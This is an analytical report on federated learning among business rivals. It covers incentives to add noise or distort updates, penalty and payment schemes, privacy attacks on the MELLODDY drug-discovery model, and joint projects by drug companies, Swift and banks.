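Since each company can subtract its own noise from the joint result, adding more noise hurts only the others. Every company therefore wants to add more, and the game has no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise. If there is an upper limit, every company adds the maximum and trusts the joint result less, as the last column of the table above shows.

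In the film ratings experiment, by contrast, a company that degraded its data harmed its own accuracy more than its partner's, so sabotage would have backfired. The results differ because a company in that experiment used the model trained on its degraded ratings, so it could not undo the damage. Removing noise is also hard in ordinary federated learning, because the noise in one round changes the next round's starting weights. Sabotage is most tempting for a company that can repair its own copy of the model, for example by training it further on clean data.

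Rivals would struggle to prove a bad motive for this kind of noise because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, it could equally come from differential privacy or from leaving out records at random.

A company may also distort its updates without wishing to harm anyone. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a company can gain by doing so when its data differs from the others'. In one example, four companies must agree on a single number *x*, and they settle on 1.25 if all of them report honestly. The first company would prefer 0 and the third would prefer 2. If the first triples its gradients, the result moves to 0.94. The first company's error then falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

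A company gains more from exaggerating its gradients when the group is small. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculate that when *N* companies estimate an average together, a company that multiplies its gradients by *a* eventually reduces its squared error to (*N*/(*a* + *N* − 1))² of the honest level. Tripling its gradients reduces the error to 69% of that level in a group of ten and 36% in a group of three.

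Some rivals might do better to contribute less openly. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) models two firms that sell predictions. Both firms' revenue falls to zero if they share their models fully, but both earn more if only the firm with the worse model shares.

### Paying for honesty

Dorner and colleagues propose a penalty for updates that stand out. Each company pays a fixed rate times the squared distance between its update and the average update, and the other companies split that payment equally. If the rate is 1 and three companies send 10, 12 and 20, the average is 14 and they pay 16, 4 and 36 before receiving their shares of each other's payments.

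| Company | Message | Penalty | Received from the others | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 26 | −22 |
| C | 20 | 36 | 10 | +26 |

The net payments add up to zero. If all the companies are honest and their data come from the same population, each company's expected payment is also zero.

In the averaging task, honesty is a Nash equilibrium if the rate exceeds 1/((*N* − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three companies and 1/80 for ten. The scheme cannot work for two companies because they are always equally far from their average, so their payments cancel out no matter what they send.

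For companies to want to take part, the group must also have at least three members and λ must be above *N*/(*N* − 1)², which is 0.75 for three companies and 0.12 for ten. A company that mainly wants to hurt its rivals is therefore easier to keep honest in a large group.

For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that a high enough penalty rate can limit noise to any chosen level. Their proof assumes that the model's error has a single lowest point and rises steeply enough around it, which is not true of neural networks in general. They therefore tested the penalty on neural networks, with writers of tweets and handwritten characters standing in for companies. In both tests, adding almost no noise was the best strategy when the rate was high enough.

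However, honest participants sometimes had to pay. At the highest rate on handwriting, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average, far less than the 0.042 by which heavy noise increased the model's error. On tweets, one in ten paid more than 0.034, compared with damage of 0.079 from moderate noise. Dorner and colleagues warn that participants who expect their data to be unusual may stay out, although a model may need that data. They also do not prove that the scheme withstands collusion. A large enough group could shift the average towards its own messages and so pay less.

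Where payments are not possible, the coordinator can instead send a noisier result to companies whose updates look suspicious. Dorner and colleagues corrected their theorem about this version after an attempt to check it formally with a language model. The corrected guarantee holds only if every company makes at least some use of the joint result. Otherwise, a company bent on sabotage could ignore that result, rely on its own data and add unlimited noise to its updates.

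Later schemes relax some of these conditions. Chakarov and colleagues designed payments for companies whose data differ, and in tests on images and text, the payments removed the benefit of distortion. Chen and Wang designed payments that need no coordinator and keep a company's total gain from cheating finite however long training lasts. Chen and Wang argue that earlier schemes for federated learning do not keep this gain finite.

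These penalties discourage companies from adding noise for privacy as well as for sabotage. Dorner et al. and Chakarov et al. both describe differential privacy as one possible source of the noise they penalise. A company that adds more noise to protect its customers would then pay rivals that add less. A consortium could avoid this by calculating the payments first and then adding an agreed amount of noise.

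### Hidden updates and verifiable contributions

The coordinator needs each company's update to calculate the penalties, but secure aggregation hides those updates. If company C in the earlier masking example had sent an update of 0 to avoid the work of training, or 30 to spoil the model, its message would have looked just as random. Masks therefore make it harder to detect free-riding and poisoning (sending updates designed to damage the model) and to reward the members who contribute most.

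One remedy is for each company to prove that its hidden update stays within bounds, such as a maximum length. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others that a hidden number has a certain property without revealing the number. If the maximum length is 1 and ten companies count equally, a saboteur can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. The proofs require extra computation. The limit restrains poisoning but doesn't stop free-riding, because an update of zeros or moderate noise still passes. It may also block a large but honest update from a company with unusual data.

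A consortium can instead score contributions by comparing models trained by different groups of members. Suppose random guessing is right 50% of the time. Company A alone reaches 70%, B alone 65%, and the two together 80%. Company C adds nothing to any group. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount a company adds across every order in which the members could join. A adds 20 points if it joins before B and 15 if it joins after, so it scores 17.5. B scores 12.5 and C scores 0.

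The full calculation covers every possible group of companies, or 1,023 groups for ten companies. It can also expose individual companies' updates, because the coordinator can subtract one group's total from another's. The consortium could prevent this by evaluating the groups inside sealed hardware or with multi-party computation, and releasing only the scores.

Even a data-quality score can reveal something a company wants to hide. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) ranked participants in image-recognition experiments by the quality of their data, although secure aggregation hid each participant's updates. They used the results to detect misbehaviour, stabilise training and measure contributions. A consortium could use such a ranking to pay members fairly, but a drug company may not want its rivals to know that its laboratory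 data is poor.

These scores are easiest to obtain when membership changes from round to round, because the coordinator can compare how much the model improves with and without each company. Requiring every company to take part in every round keeps anyone from working out a company's update by subtraction, but it also prevents that comparison. A small consortium therefore has to decide whether it needs the scores or the protection more.

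Members can also test the shared model on held-out data, which are records not used for training. If each member tests the model on its own records and reports the result, it does not have to share those records, but it can misreport. A common test set makes the results comparable, but some members have to reveal records to create it, and it favours companies whose customers resemble those in the set. Either method can show that the shared model has a problem, but not which member caused it, unless the consortium also tests models trained without some of the members.

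### Artificial data and payments between rivals

Companies can also improve their contributions by adding artificial records to their real ones, which helps when they have few examples of some category. *A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Pham, 2025) proposed CoCoGen, a framework in which competing organisations decide how many such records to generate. The payments between rivals described earlier, from *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), are part of an extended version called CoCoGen+.

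In each round of CoCoGen+, the coordinator recommends a number of artificial records to each organisation. The organisations generate them, train on the mixture and send their updates, and the coordinator then settles the payments. An organisation's utility is its gain from the better shared model, plus or minus these payments, minus its competition loss and computing costs. The competition loss that the payments leave uncovered depends on

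$$\theta_n=\sum_{n'\neq n}\gamma_{n,n'}\,(\phi_{n'}-\xi)$$

Here *γ* measures how strongly two organisations compete, *φ* is what the rival earns per unit of the gap between their contributions, and *ξ* is the payment per unit of that gap. A higher *θ_n* makes an organisation generate fewer records, because more of the benefit goes to its rivals. The game has a single equilibrium, which the coordinator can calculate in a few milliseconds.

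The experiments simulated ten organisations, each with 50 to 150 real images. Under moderate competition, raising *ξ* from 10 to 200 increased the number of artificial images by 107% on the easiest task and 33% on the hardest. The next table compares the organisations' combined benefit under strong competition with that of ordinary federated learning, with no artificial data or competition.

| Image set | Artificial data, no payments | Artificial data and payments (*ξ* = 90) | Artificial data, no competition |
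|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7 | 18 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 types of object) | 14 | 33 | 87 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 types of object) | 238 | 306 | 413 |

Payments recovered between 23% and 39% of the benefit lost to competition. When every organisation generated the maximum of 24,000 images, computing costs outweighed the gains and the combined benefit fell below that of ordinary federated learning. The payments did little for individual organisations. On Fashion-MNIST, raising *ξ* from 10 to 200 improved the utility of those with the smallest and largest datasets by less than 0.3%.

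The two versions give opposite results on competition. Nguyen and Pham reported that stronger competition led organisations to generate more data, and that CoCoGen outperformed the same system without competition. In CoCoGen+, stronger competition reduces data generation, and removing competition always gives the best result. The later version measures contributions and competition differently. Its result is more plausible, since a company has less reason to invest when its rivals benefit, but the reversal shows that the results depend heavily on the chosen formulas.

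CoCoGen+ estimates each organisation's contribution from the amount of data it trains on and pays more to those with more, but it does not check those contributions. An organisation could therefore profit by overstating its data or by cheaply generating useless records. Equal-gain contracts guard against organisations under-declaring their data, but they do not check the quality of the records either.

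### Which techniques encourage joining and which encourage good contributions

The evidence on these incentives comes from mathematical models and simulated companies, so it shows the direction of each effect more reliably than its size.

| Measure | Effect on the incentive to join | Effect on the incentive to contribute well |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Raises it, because the coordinator cannot study a company's update | Lowers it, because useless updates are harder to trace |
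| Noise that each company chooses | Raises it for a cautious company, lowers it for its partners | Lowers it, because others share the cost of the noise |
| An agreed level of noise for each record | Raises it if leakage of records is the main worry | Changes it little, if members can check that everyone adds the agreed amount |
| Noise that hides a whole company | Lowers it in small groups, because the model is hardly worth having | Lowers it, because good data barely improves the model |
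| Sealed hardware that checks and scores updates | Raises it for companies that trust the chip maker | Raises it, because poor updates affect the score |
| Penalties for unusual updates | Lowers it for companies with unusual data | Raises it, but also discourages privacy noise |
| Payments for larger contributions | Raises it for companies with a lot of data | Raises it if the consortium can measure contributions |

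Secure aggregation therefore works best alongside something that discourages poor contributions, such as a contract that allows code audits or a program in sealed hardware that scores updates without showing them to anyone. Rivals that want differential privacy should agree on the amount of noise and add it once to the total, since a company that sets its own level can harm its competitors by adding too much and claim that it was protecting privacy.

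## What have rival drug companies done?

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies trained models together in the MELLODDY project. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), they were the first to train AI tools jointly without revealing their data. Smaller groups of rivals have followed, and one large firm, Eli Lilly, now offers other companies its models in return for training on their data.

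### A shared trunk and private heads

Early in drug discovery, models can help a company decide which molecules to make and test. They predict the results of assays, which are laboratory tests of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein or poisons liver cells. *MELLODDY* (2022), the project's results paper, reports more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules from some 40,000 assays. The companies contributed well beyond the original plan, which was for more than a billion measurements on more than 10 million molecules, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. Most of the measurements came from quick screening tests that only supported the training, and about 100 million belonged to the main prediction tasks.

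The companies rarely ran the same assays, and they kept their own assays secret. Oldenhof and colleagues describe how they divided the model into two parts to deal with this. A common trunk turns a molecule into a list of numbers that is useful for many predictions. Each company's private head turns that list into predictions for the company's own assays:

$$h=f(W_0\,x),\qquad \hat y_n=W_n\,h$$

Here *x* is the molecule's fingerprint, a long list of zeros and ones showing which chemical fragments it contains. *W*₀ holds the trunk's weights, *f* is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and *W_n* holds the weights of company *n*'s head. In each round, a company computed gradients for both parts, sent in the trunk gradients, and used the head gradients only on its own copy.

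The private heads kept secret which biological targets a company was studying. The project rated leaking this information as severe as revealing a compound. The private heads also limited how much competitive advantage a company lost by taking part, because a rival received a better way of describing molecules but could not predict the results of another company's assays unless it had its own data for similar ones. For assays that several companies buy from the same contract laboratories, the platform could also provide a shared head, open only to companies that contributed results.

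The companies hid their gradients from one another and from the coordinator using secure aggregation, but changed the version designed for phones in two ways. They dropped the procedure that repairs the total when a participant disappears, because all ten companies had to take part in every round. They also added another mask, which every company knew but the coordinator, a server run by the French company Owkin, did not. The server could therefore add up the gradients but could not read even the total.

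Each company moved its data, but only into an Amazon cloud account that it controlled. Before uploading the data, it replaced the chemical structures with fingerprints and removed the names of assays and targets, so that each assay became a numbered column. This safeguard was weaker than it sounds, because other researchers had already turned fingerprints back into molecules with reasonable accuracy. Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) therefore assume that an attacker can do the same in *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, a study of the project's risks.

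An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the platform. Each company's experts reviewed the findings and the code, and all ten companies approved the platform. After the audit, at least three of the companies had to review every change to the code before it went live.

### What the ten companies gained

All ten companies got better models than they could train alone. Oldenhof and colleagues measure the gains as a share of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one. Joint training typically closed 4% of that gap for models that classify molecules as active or inactive, and 2% for models that estimate how active a molecule is.

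The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the gains modest and gives the scores of the models each company had trained on its own. Classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and regression models scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Closing 4% of the gap to a perfect score would raise a classification score of 0.70 to about 0.71, and closing 2% would raise a regression score of 0.35 to about 0.36.

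The joint models also gave confident predictions for a wider range of molecules. The improvement was 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the review. This wider range may matter more than a slightly higher score to a chemist looking for unfamiliar kinds of molecule. Gains were markedly larger for assays that measure safety and how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less.

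NVIDIA, one of the technology companies involved, put the cost of the project at $20 million over three years. Computing was a small part of this, costing $1.19 million in the third year, when the companies ran 219 separate training plans. A typical plan took between a day and a half and eleven days. The platform was decentralised, so only a company's own staff could enter its system, and one company's mistake could mean extra work for the other nine.

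Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies gained little from MELLODDY if they contributed a lot of data, and more if they contributed little. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's models. The large contributors nevertheless stayed for all three years. Their models did improve, and because the heads were private, smaller contributors made their larger gains mostly on their own assays.

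Secure aggregation also made it hard to correct the imbalance with payments. Oldenhof and colleagues say this becomes critical if the members sell the joint model and must divide the proceeds. They suggest that companies could score their own contributions, with a technical check against dishonest reporting.

### What MELLODDY could still leak

Pejo and colleagues tested how much a curious member could learn. They divided a public database of molecules among ten imaginary companies, giving the smallest 256 molecules and the largest 68,359. They then trained a small version of the model under secure aggregation.

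Their most successful attack exploited the molecules' fingerprints. Each fingerprint has 32,000 positions, of which fewer than 70 are typically filled. If a molecule is in a batch of training data, the weights connected to its filled positions will usually have nonzero gradients. The attacker picks a molecule and checks whether more than half of the weights at each of its filled positions have nonzero gradients. This requires only the summed gradients that every member receives, so the attacker doesn't need its own model or laboratory data.

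The attack gave the right answer 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It never missed a molecule that was there, but it raised a false alarm for about a third of the batches without the molecule. A rival that checked 1,000 candidate molecules, ten of which were in the batch, would identify all ten but also wrongly flag about 350 others. The rival could rule out some of these false alarms by repeating the test over many rounds.

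Another attack tried to infer whether given data had been used to train the finished trunk, and it was right 62% of the time. The attacker had to train a copy of the trunk on laboratory results similar to the members' own, which a drug company has but the coordinator does not.

Neither attack reveals which company used the molecule, as long as the membership stays the same. Oldenhof and colleagues tested a change in membership by having one company leave after 30 passes through the data, then running 30 more without it. The attack detected one of that company's molecules in 26 of the 30 passes before it left and in none afterwards. The odds of this pattern arising by chance are about 4 in 10 trillion, so the remaining members could be practically certain whose molecule it was. The researchers suggest addressing this by contract, for example by letting companies join or leave only in groups.

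Pejo and colleagues also calculate a 93% chance that at least one of the two attacks succeeds, and conclude that the risk needs mitigation. The conclusion is fair, but the figure is inflated, because the same method would give two coin tosses a 75% chance of at least one success.

The project rejected differential privacy, even though it offered a proven defence. The researchers tested it under easy conditions, protecting single molecules rather than whole companies and training on all the data in one place. With little noise the model worked well, but ε was 184,365, too high to guarantee any privacy. With enough noise to bring ε down to 7.3, still a weak guarantee, the model became useless. The simulated banks described earlier got much better results with record-level noise. One likely reason is that the drug model had to learn 2,808 tasks, many of them from few molecules, whereas the banks'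 model had one task and plenty of payments to learn from.

The researchers then looked for cheaper defences, mainly ways of sending fewer gradients.

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Attack on gradients | Attack on finished trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 82.4% | 62.0% |
| Leave out the smallest gradients | 73.4% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Send a random 20% of gradients | 54.3% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
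| Send a random 80% of gradients | 55.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

*Results of Pejo and colleagues. An attack that scores 50% does no better than guessing.*

Leaving out the smallest gradients defeated one attack, nearly defeated the other and improved the model. But this is hard to combine with secure aggregation, because every company must send the same entries and each has different small gradients. The real platform therefore used a random selection of entries, the same for every company in each round. This badly damaged the model in the small test, but evidently not the full-scale models, since they still outperformed the companies' own models.

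These experiments used public data and considered only members that follow the rules, but later work also found privacy risks. Ngo et al. (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, find that adding other companies' updates hides a very long update poorly, even in a single round. *Publishing neural networks in drug discovery might compromise training data privacy* (2025) tested models that an attacker can only query and found significant leaks with every dataset and type of network. The molecules most at risk belonged to rare classes, which are often the most valuable. These leaks matter to any consortium that plans to sell or publish its model.

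### Five companies and a model of protein structure

The largest results since MELLODDY come from the AI Structural Biology Network, a group of nine drug companies. Apheris, a Berlin company that sells federated-learning software, runs the network and is the source of nearly everything known about its results.

The network's first project was on co-folding, or predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein together with the molecule attached to it. Two models that do this, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 and the open-source OpenFold3 from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, were trained mainly on public structures. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* counts more than 240,000 structures in the main public archive, of which only about 10,600 include an approved or experimental drug. Drug companies have many more of these in their own files.

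AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson began the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative in March 2025. Astex Pharmaceuticals, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined that October, according to Apheris' *AISB Network expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with three new pharma contributors* (2025). The five companies contributed 20,167 structures, roughly tripling the number available with drug-like molecules. Each contributed several thousand, so none had to give up a large lead. They also shared a reason to cooperate, since drug companies fund open models to avoid depending on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

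Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the training. Each company used 16 advanced graphics processors in its own computing environment. In each round, it ran ten training steps, sent out an update of about 2 gigabytes, waited for the other four companies, and continued from the combined model. Because everyone had to wait for the slowest company, a 24-second delay at one company in each round would add 40 minutes for all five over 100 rounds. Apheris chose this design so that all five would contribute equally, and a company that was not ready had to wait for the next training cycle.

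The project went from the first joint training run to the finished model in under ten weeks, but much of the work came before that. The companies had to get security approvals, agree on how to prepare their structures, and decide how to set some aside for testing without revealing them. They had to resolve disagreements about data by discussion, since no company could inspect another's files.

The companies tested the result on 1,056 private structures they had kept out of training. The starting and final scores in the table come from Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*.

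| Measure | OpenFold3 before | After joint training | Lead over best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality prediction of how protein and molecule fit together | 35.6% | 52.1% | 11 points |
| Molecule placed correctly, to within 2 ångströms | 28.9% | 46.8% | 10 points |

*An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of an atom.*

These gains are far larger than MELLODDY's, although the two projects measured different things from different starting points. The best public model is the fairer comparison, because a company could have switched to it without joining a joint project. Against that model, the gain is 10 or 11 points rather than 17 or 18. The new model still misplaced the molecule more than half the time. The test structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so the test is relevant to them but gives little evidence of how well the model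 would work for anyone else.

A company deciding whether to join most needs to know how well it could have done with its own structures alone. Apheris states that the joint model beat every model trained on a single company's data, but gives no figures for those models. If the best of them reached 50% on the first measure, joining gained that company 2 points; if it reached 42%, the gain was 10 points. The published totals combine the benefit of using private data with the benefit of using rivals' data, and only the second is a reason to work with rivals.

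### Protections that the five companies used

The structures stayed in each company's own environment, and only changes to the model's weights went out. The companies' systems could open a connection to the coordinator, but nobody outside could open one to them. Apheris lists further protections for the network as a whole:

- Each company sets access rules that decide which computations may run on its data.
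- Attack tests check whether a trained model leaks confidential information or lets anyone reconstruct the data.
- Contracts separate what each company owned before from what the group produces.

Apheris writes that it combined the updates in a "privacy-preserving manner" but doesn't name a method, and its account of the training mentions neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. If the updates arrived unmasked, the companies were relying on Apheris' neutrality and on their contracts, as did the working projects that Kuo, Yadav and Smith heard about in their interviews. The training design also gave some protection, because each update combined ten training steps, each based on eight batches of data.

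Attack testing is useful, but a failed attack does not prove a model is safe. MELLODDY's researchers published their attacks and how often each succeeded, so that others could judge them or try better ones. Apheris says its tests confirm the models do not leak, but its public summary does not describe the attacks.

The companies that took part own the finished model's weights, according to Apheris. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, quoting a 2025 report in Nature, says there were no plans to offer the model beyond member companies. Amsen, however, writes that the companies would train OpenFold3 to improve the public tool for everyone. An OpenFold representative told Drug Discovery Online (2025) that the model's performance would be public. Most likely, outsiders get the original OpenFold3 and the test scores, while the improved weights stay with the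 five companies.

Unlike MELLODDY's members, these five companies all received the same complete model, so the risk of competition loss is greater in theory. In practice, each company must still work out which proteins are worth pursuing, because the model only predicts how any molecule fits any protein. Each can also keep training its copy on structures it has not shared.

### A second round with binding data

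In September 2026, three of the five companies, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, started another project with AstraZeneca. The project, AISB Bind, will train a model to predict how tightly a molecule binds to its target. Companies would use the model to search large collections of molecules by computer and to improve promising ones.

This is better evidence of willingness than any statement by the operator, because the three companies have seen the scores of their single-company models and know how much staff time and legal work the first project took. Astex and Takeda are not among the founders of AISB Bind. That doesn't necessarily mean they were disappointed, since companies in the network choose each project separately according to their scientific priorities.

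The new project also requires more from its members, who contribute structures, measurements of how strongly molecules bind and act, and results from mass screening. MELLODDY's companies treated measurements of this kind as trade secrets and trained private heads on them, whereas Apheris describes AISB Bind as one shared model. Because the project has only four members, a company that detects a leak knows it came from one of three rivals.

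### The ADMET network

Apheris runs another network for models of ADMET (absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity), which predict what the body does to a drug and whether the drug does harm. MELLODDY's largest gains came in this area. *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, an Apheris article by the scientist who led AstraZeneca's part in MELLODDY, attributes this to the fact that many companies measure similar properties, so one company's results help with another's predictions. The article argues that how well the companies' data complement each other matters more than the number of molecules.

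The author now works for a company that sells such networks, but the argument fits the results and helps explain Buchanan's complaint. A large contributor gains little from a small partner whose data resemble part of its own. It gains more from a partner that has run the same tests on different molecules.

ADMET may also suit rivals because it is less sensitive. Nearly every drug company has to find out whether its molecules damage the liver, whatever disease it is working on. Better predictions help each company avoid failed experiments without revealing which diseases its rivals are working on. But a company's list of molecules is still secret, and a shared ADMET model can leak it in the ways Pejo and colleagues describe.

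Apheris points out that large companies can build reliable models from decades of their own results. Small companies often cannot, so they have the most to gain from training models together, which raises the question of why a large company would help them.

### Lilly's offer to smaller firms

Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through its TuneLab platform. The first models offered predict ADMET properties and whether a drug candidate is practical to manufacture. In return, the companies let Lilly train the models on their data through federated learning. Aliza Apple, who heads TuneLab, told Amsen that improving the models is "the entire premise of the project".

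More than 600 companies applied when TuneLab opened in 2025, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50. Lilly interviews applicants and judges how rigorous their science is and whether the platform fits their needs. This selection partly replaces the payments and penalties in the theoretical schemes by keeping out firms with poor data.

The arrangement differs from a consortium of equals. A small firm gets models that it could not build, and in return it helps improve the models of a much larger company. Lilly decides who joins and which of its models to offer, so it can keep back any that give it an edge over its main rivals. In the models of competition discussed earlier, a market leader loses by giving its best model to smaller competitors, but the firms in those models sell to the same customers. A start-up with one or two drug candidates may hardly compete with Lilly.

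The demand shows that many small companies accept such terms, or at least want to hear them, but not how much the 50 have contributed or how much Lilly's models have improved.

| Project | What members give | What they receive | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Gradients for the common trunk | The trunk, which each company combines with its own head | Each company controls its own head, and all ten have the trunk |
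| Federated OpenFold3 | Updates from several thousand structures each | The same complete model | The five participating companies own the weights |
| AISB Bind (under way) | Updates from structures, binding measurements and screening results | One shared model | The participating companies, under the network's rules |
| Lilly TuneLab | Training signals from their own data | Use of models that Lilly offers | Lilly chooses the models and the members |

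*The entries for Federated OpenFold3 and AISB Bind rest on statements by Apheris.*

### When the data do not exist

Drug companies continue to start new groups. Five of them are running a pilot called FAITE for biologic drugs such as antibodies. Marti Head of Amgen says companies test these drugs under such different conditions that models trained on one firm's data work poorly elsewhere.

Some of the most experienced people doubt that more federated learning is the best next step. Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY at AstraZeneca, told Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it. Existing records cover a narrow set of molecules, mostly ones relevant to well-known diseases, and combining ten such records does not fill the gaps they share. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) similarly argues that the whole industry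 has too little data from animal tests and patients.

AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project led by Pfizer and the non-profit Structural Genomics Consortium that measures how proteins interact with billions of small molecules and publishes the results. OpenBind, a British-led project, hopes laboratories will eventually publish a total of half a million structures of proteins with molecules attached, about 25 times as many as the five companies contributed in secret. Companies that publish new data don't need masks, noise or private heads, but they give up any advantage the data would have given them over firms that contributed nothing.

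## What have banks and other rivals tried, and what holds companies back?

Banks have been more cautious than drug companies. In two recent projects, they trained fraud detectors on invented payments, which tested the technology without putting real records at risk.

### Swift's two experiments

Swift carries payment messages for more than 11,500 banks and other customers, and its members own it. This makes it a natural coordinator for competing banks. In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced the results of two experiments with 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo.

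One experiment let a bank check its suspicions about an account against what other banks knew, in real time and across borders, while customer data stayed private. If the answer comes quickly enough, the bank can stop the payment.

In the other, the banks used federated learning to train a model that spots unusual payments. They trained it on ten million artificial transactions between the participants. The joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

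That result is hard to interpret because Swift's announcement gives neither the detection rates nor the number of false alarms. The share of frauds caught could have risen from 10% to 20%, or from 45% to 90%. A model can also catch more fraud by flagging more payments, but a bank then has to investigate every payment flagged.

The plans for the experiment included strong protections. According to *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024), the banks would start from Swift's existing fraud model, and a server inside a trusted execution environment would combine their updates using secure aggregation. When Swift announced the results, it mentioned "privacy-enhancing technologies" without naming them, so the final set-up may have differed. A Swift spokesperson had also told GTR that the pilot would test whether anyone could extract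 data from the trained models (*Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*), but the announcement gives no result for that test.

Testing on artificial payments leaves several questions open. Programmers decide in advance what a fraud looks like, whereas real criminals change their methods when a bank blocks them. Artificial records can also share one format, while real ones are messier. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) describes a US payments industry with plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what the data means. And a bank gives away no secrets by contributing invented payments, so the trial showed that 13 institutions would spend time on joint training, but not that they would let a shared model learn from their customers' payments.

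Swift (2025) said in a companion article that it planned to recruit more participants and then run a second phase with real transactions. Fifteen months later, there seems to be no public report that this phase has begun, though Swift may be preparing or running it without publicity.

In a separate project, Swift planned to test an upgrade to its own Payment Controls service on customers' live payment traffic (Swift, 2024). The upgrade uses a model that learns from past activity on Swift's network, so the banks do not have to train one together.

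### Five simulated banks

The simulation by Roth and colleagues, described earlier, includes many of the details missing from Swift's announcement. About one in 180 of its invented payments was fraudulent. The table converts the models' F1 scores into numbers of frauds, assuming that each model has as many false alarms as missed frauds.

| How the banks trained the model | F1 score | Frauds caught out of 1,000 | False alarms |
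|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 0.643 | 643 | 357 |
| Jointly, with ε = 1 for each payment | 0.791 | 791 | 209 |
| Jointly, without noise | 0.903 | 903 | 97 |
| On everyone's records in one place | 0.925 | 925 | 75 |

*The model with noise trained for 100 rounds and the others for 20.*

Joint training therefore did nearly as well as pooling the records. It also worked quickly, with scores levelling off after three to five rounds.

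Joint training helped mainly with frauds that a bank had not seen. The researchers invented four kinds: a payment made far from the customer's expected location, a large payment from an account only hours old, sudden activity in a dormant account, and far more transactions than normal for that type of account. After joint training, banks scored above 0.94 on kinds of fraud missing from their own data. A real bank has probably seen most common frauds, so it would gain more from joint training when a new fraud appears at another bank first.

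The set-up left out two of the main obstacles to collaboration. The banks all had the same number of payments, so none had a large advantage to lose, and the researchers assumed that every bank was honest. They recommend adding secure aggregation and running the model on real payments in "shadow mode", where the bank does not act on its predictions.

### Do banks compete on fraud?

Fraud looks like an easy area for banks to cooperate on. Few customers choose a bank for its fraud model, so a bank is unlikely to lose many customers by helping a rival detect fraud. The banks' data also complement each other. When a criminal tricks someone into sending money, the victim's bank sees the payment leave and another bank sees where the money goes next.

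Banks were sharing fraud data long before federated learning existed. According to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), a talk abstract, the company Jaywing brought major banks together in 2004 to share data on application fraud, in which people lie to get an account or a loan. US regulators also encourage some sharing. Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, reports that the Treasury's financial-crime agency has specified what banks may share to stop scams. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, welcomed this but wants Congress to write protection for such sharing into law.

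However, according to the same talk abstract, banks do compete in one way. When one bank strengthens its defences, criminals move to institutions with weaker ones, often smaller banks and financial start-ups. A well-defended bank therefore benefits when its rivals are easier targets.

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 frauds a year against two banks. Bank A stops 90% of attempts and bank B stops 60%, so the criminals aim 200 attempts at A and 800 at B. The banks then train a joint model that stops 92%, so the criminals no longer have a reason to prefer B and divide their attempts equally.

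| | Frauds that succeed at A | Frauds that succeed at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank uses its own model | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| Both use the joint model | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Bank A has a better model than before but suffers twice as many frauds. It benefits only if the joint model deters enough criminals to cut total fraud attempts by more than half. The market leader in Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis faces a similar problem, except that it loses customers, while the bank loses its relative safety.

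Banks can be secretive about fraud too. A researcher who built a fraud-detection prototype told Kuo and colleagues that the company involved would not reveal its fraud rate, so the team used typical industry figures. Data on fraud is probably easier to share than data on lending or prices, but a bank with strong defences could still lose some of its advantage over rivals by sharing it.

### Insurers and chemical companies

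Insurers also share limited data to catch fraud, but they rarely share detailed claims records. A group of actuaries tested what insurers might gain from doing so, using a public dataset of French car-insurance claims divided among ten imaginary insurers. The joint model explained 5.34% of the deviance, compared with 3.82% for the best model trained by a single insurer. A model that predicted the same claim rate for every driver would explain 0%. Both figures are low because chance plays a large part in who has an accident.

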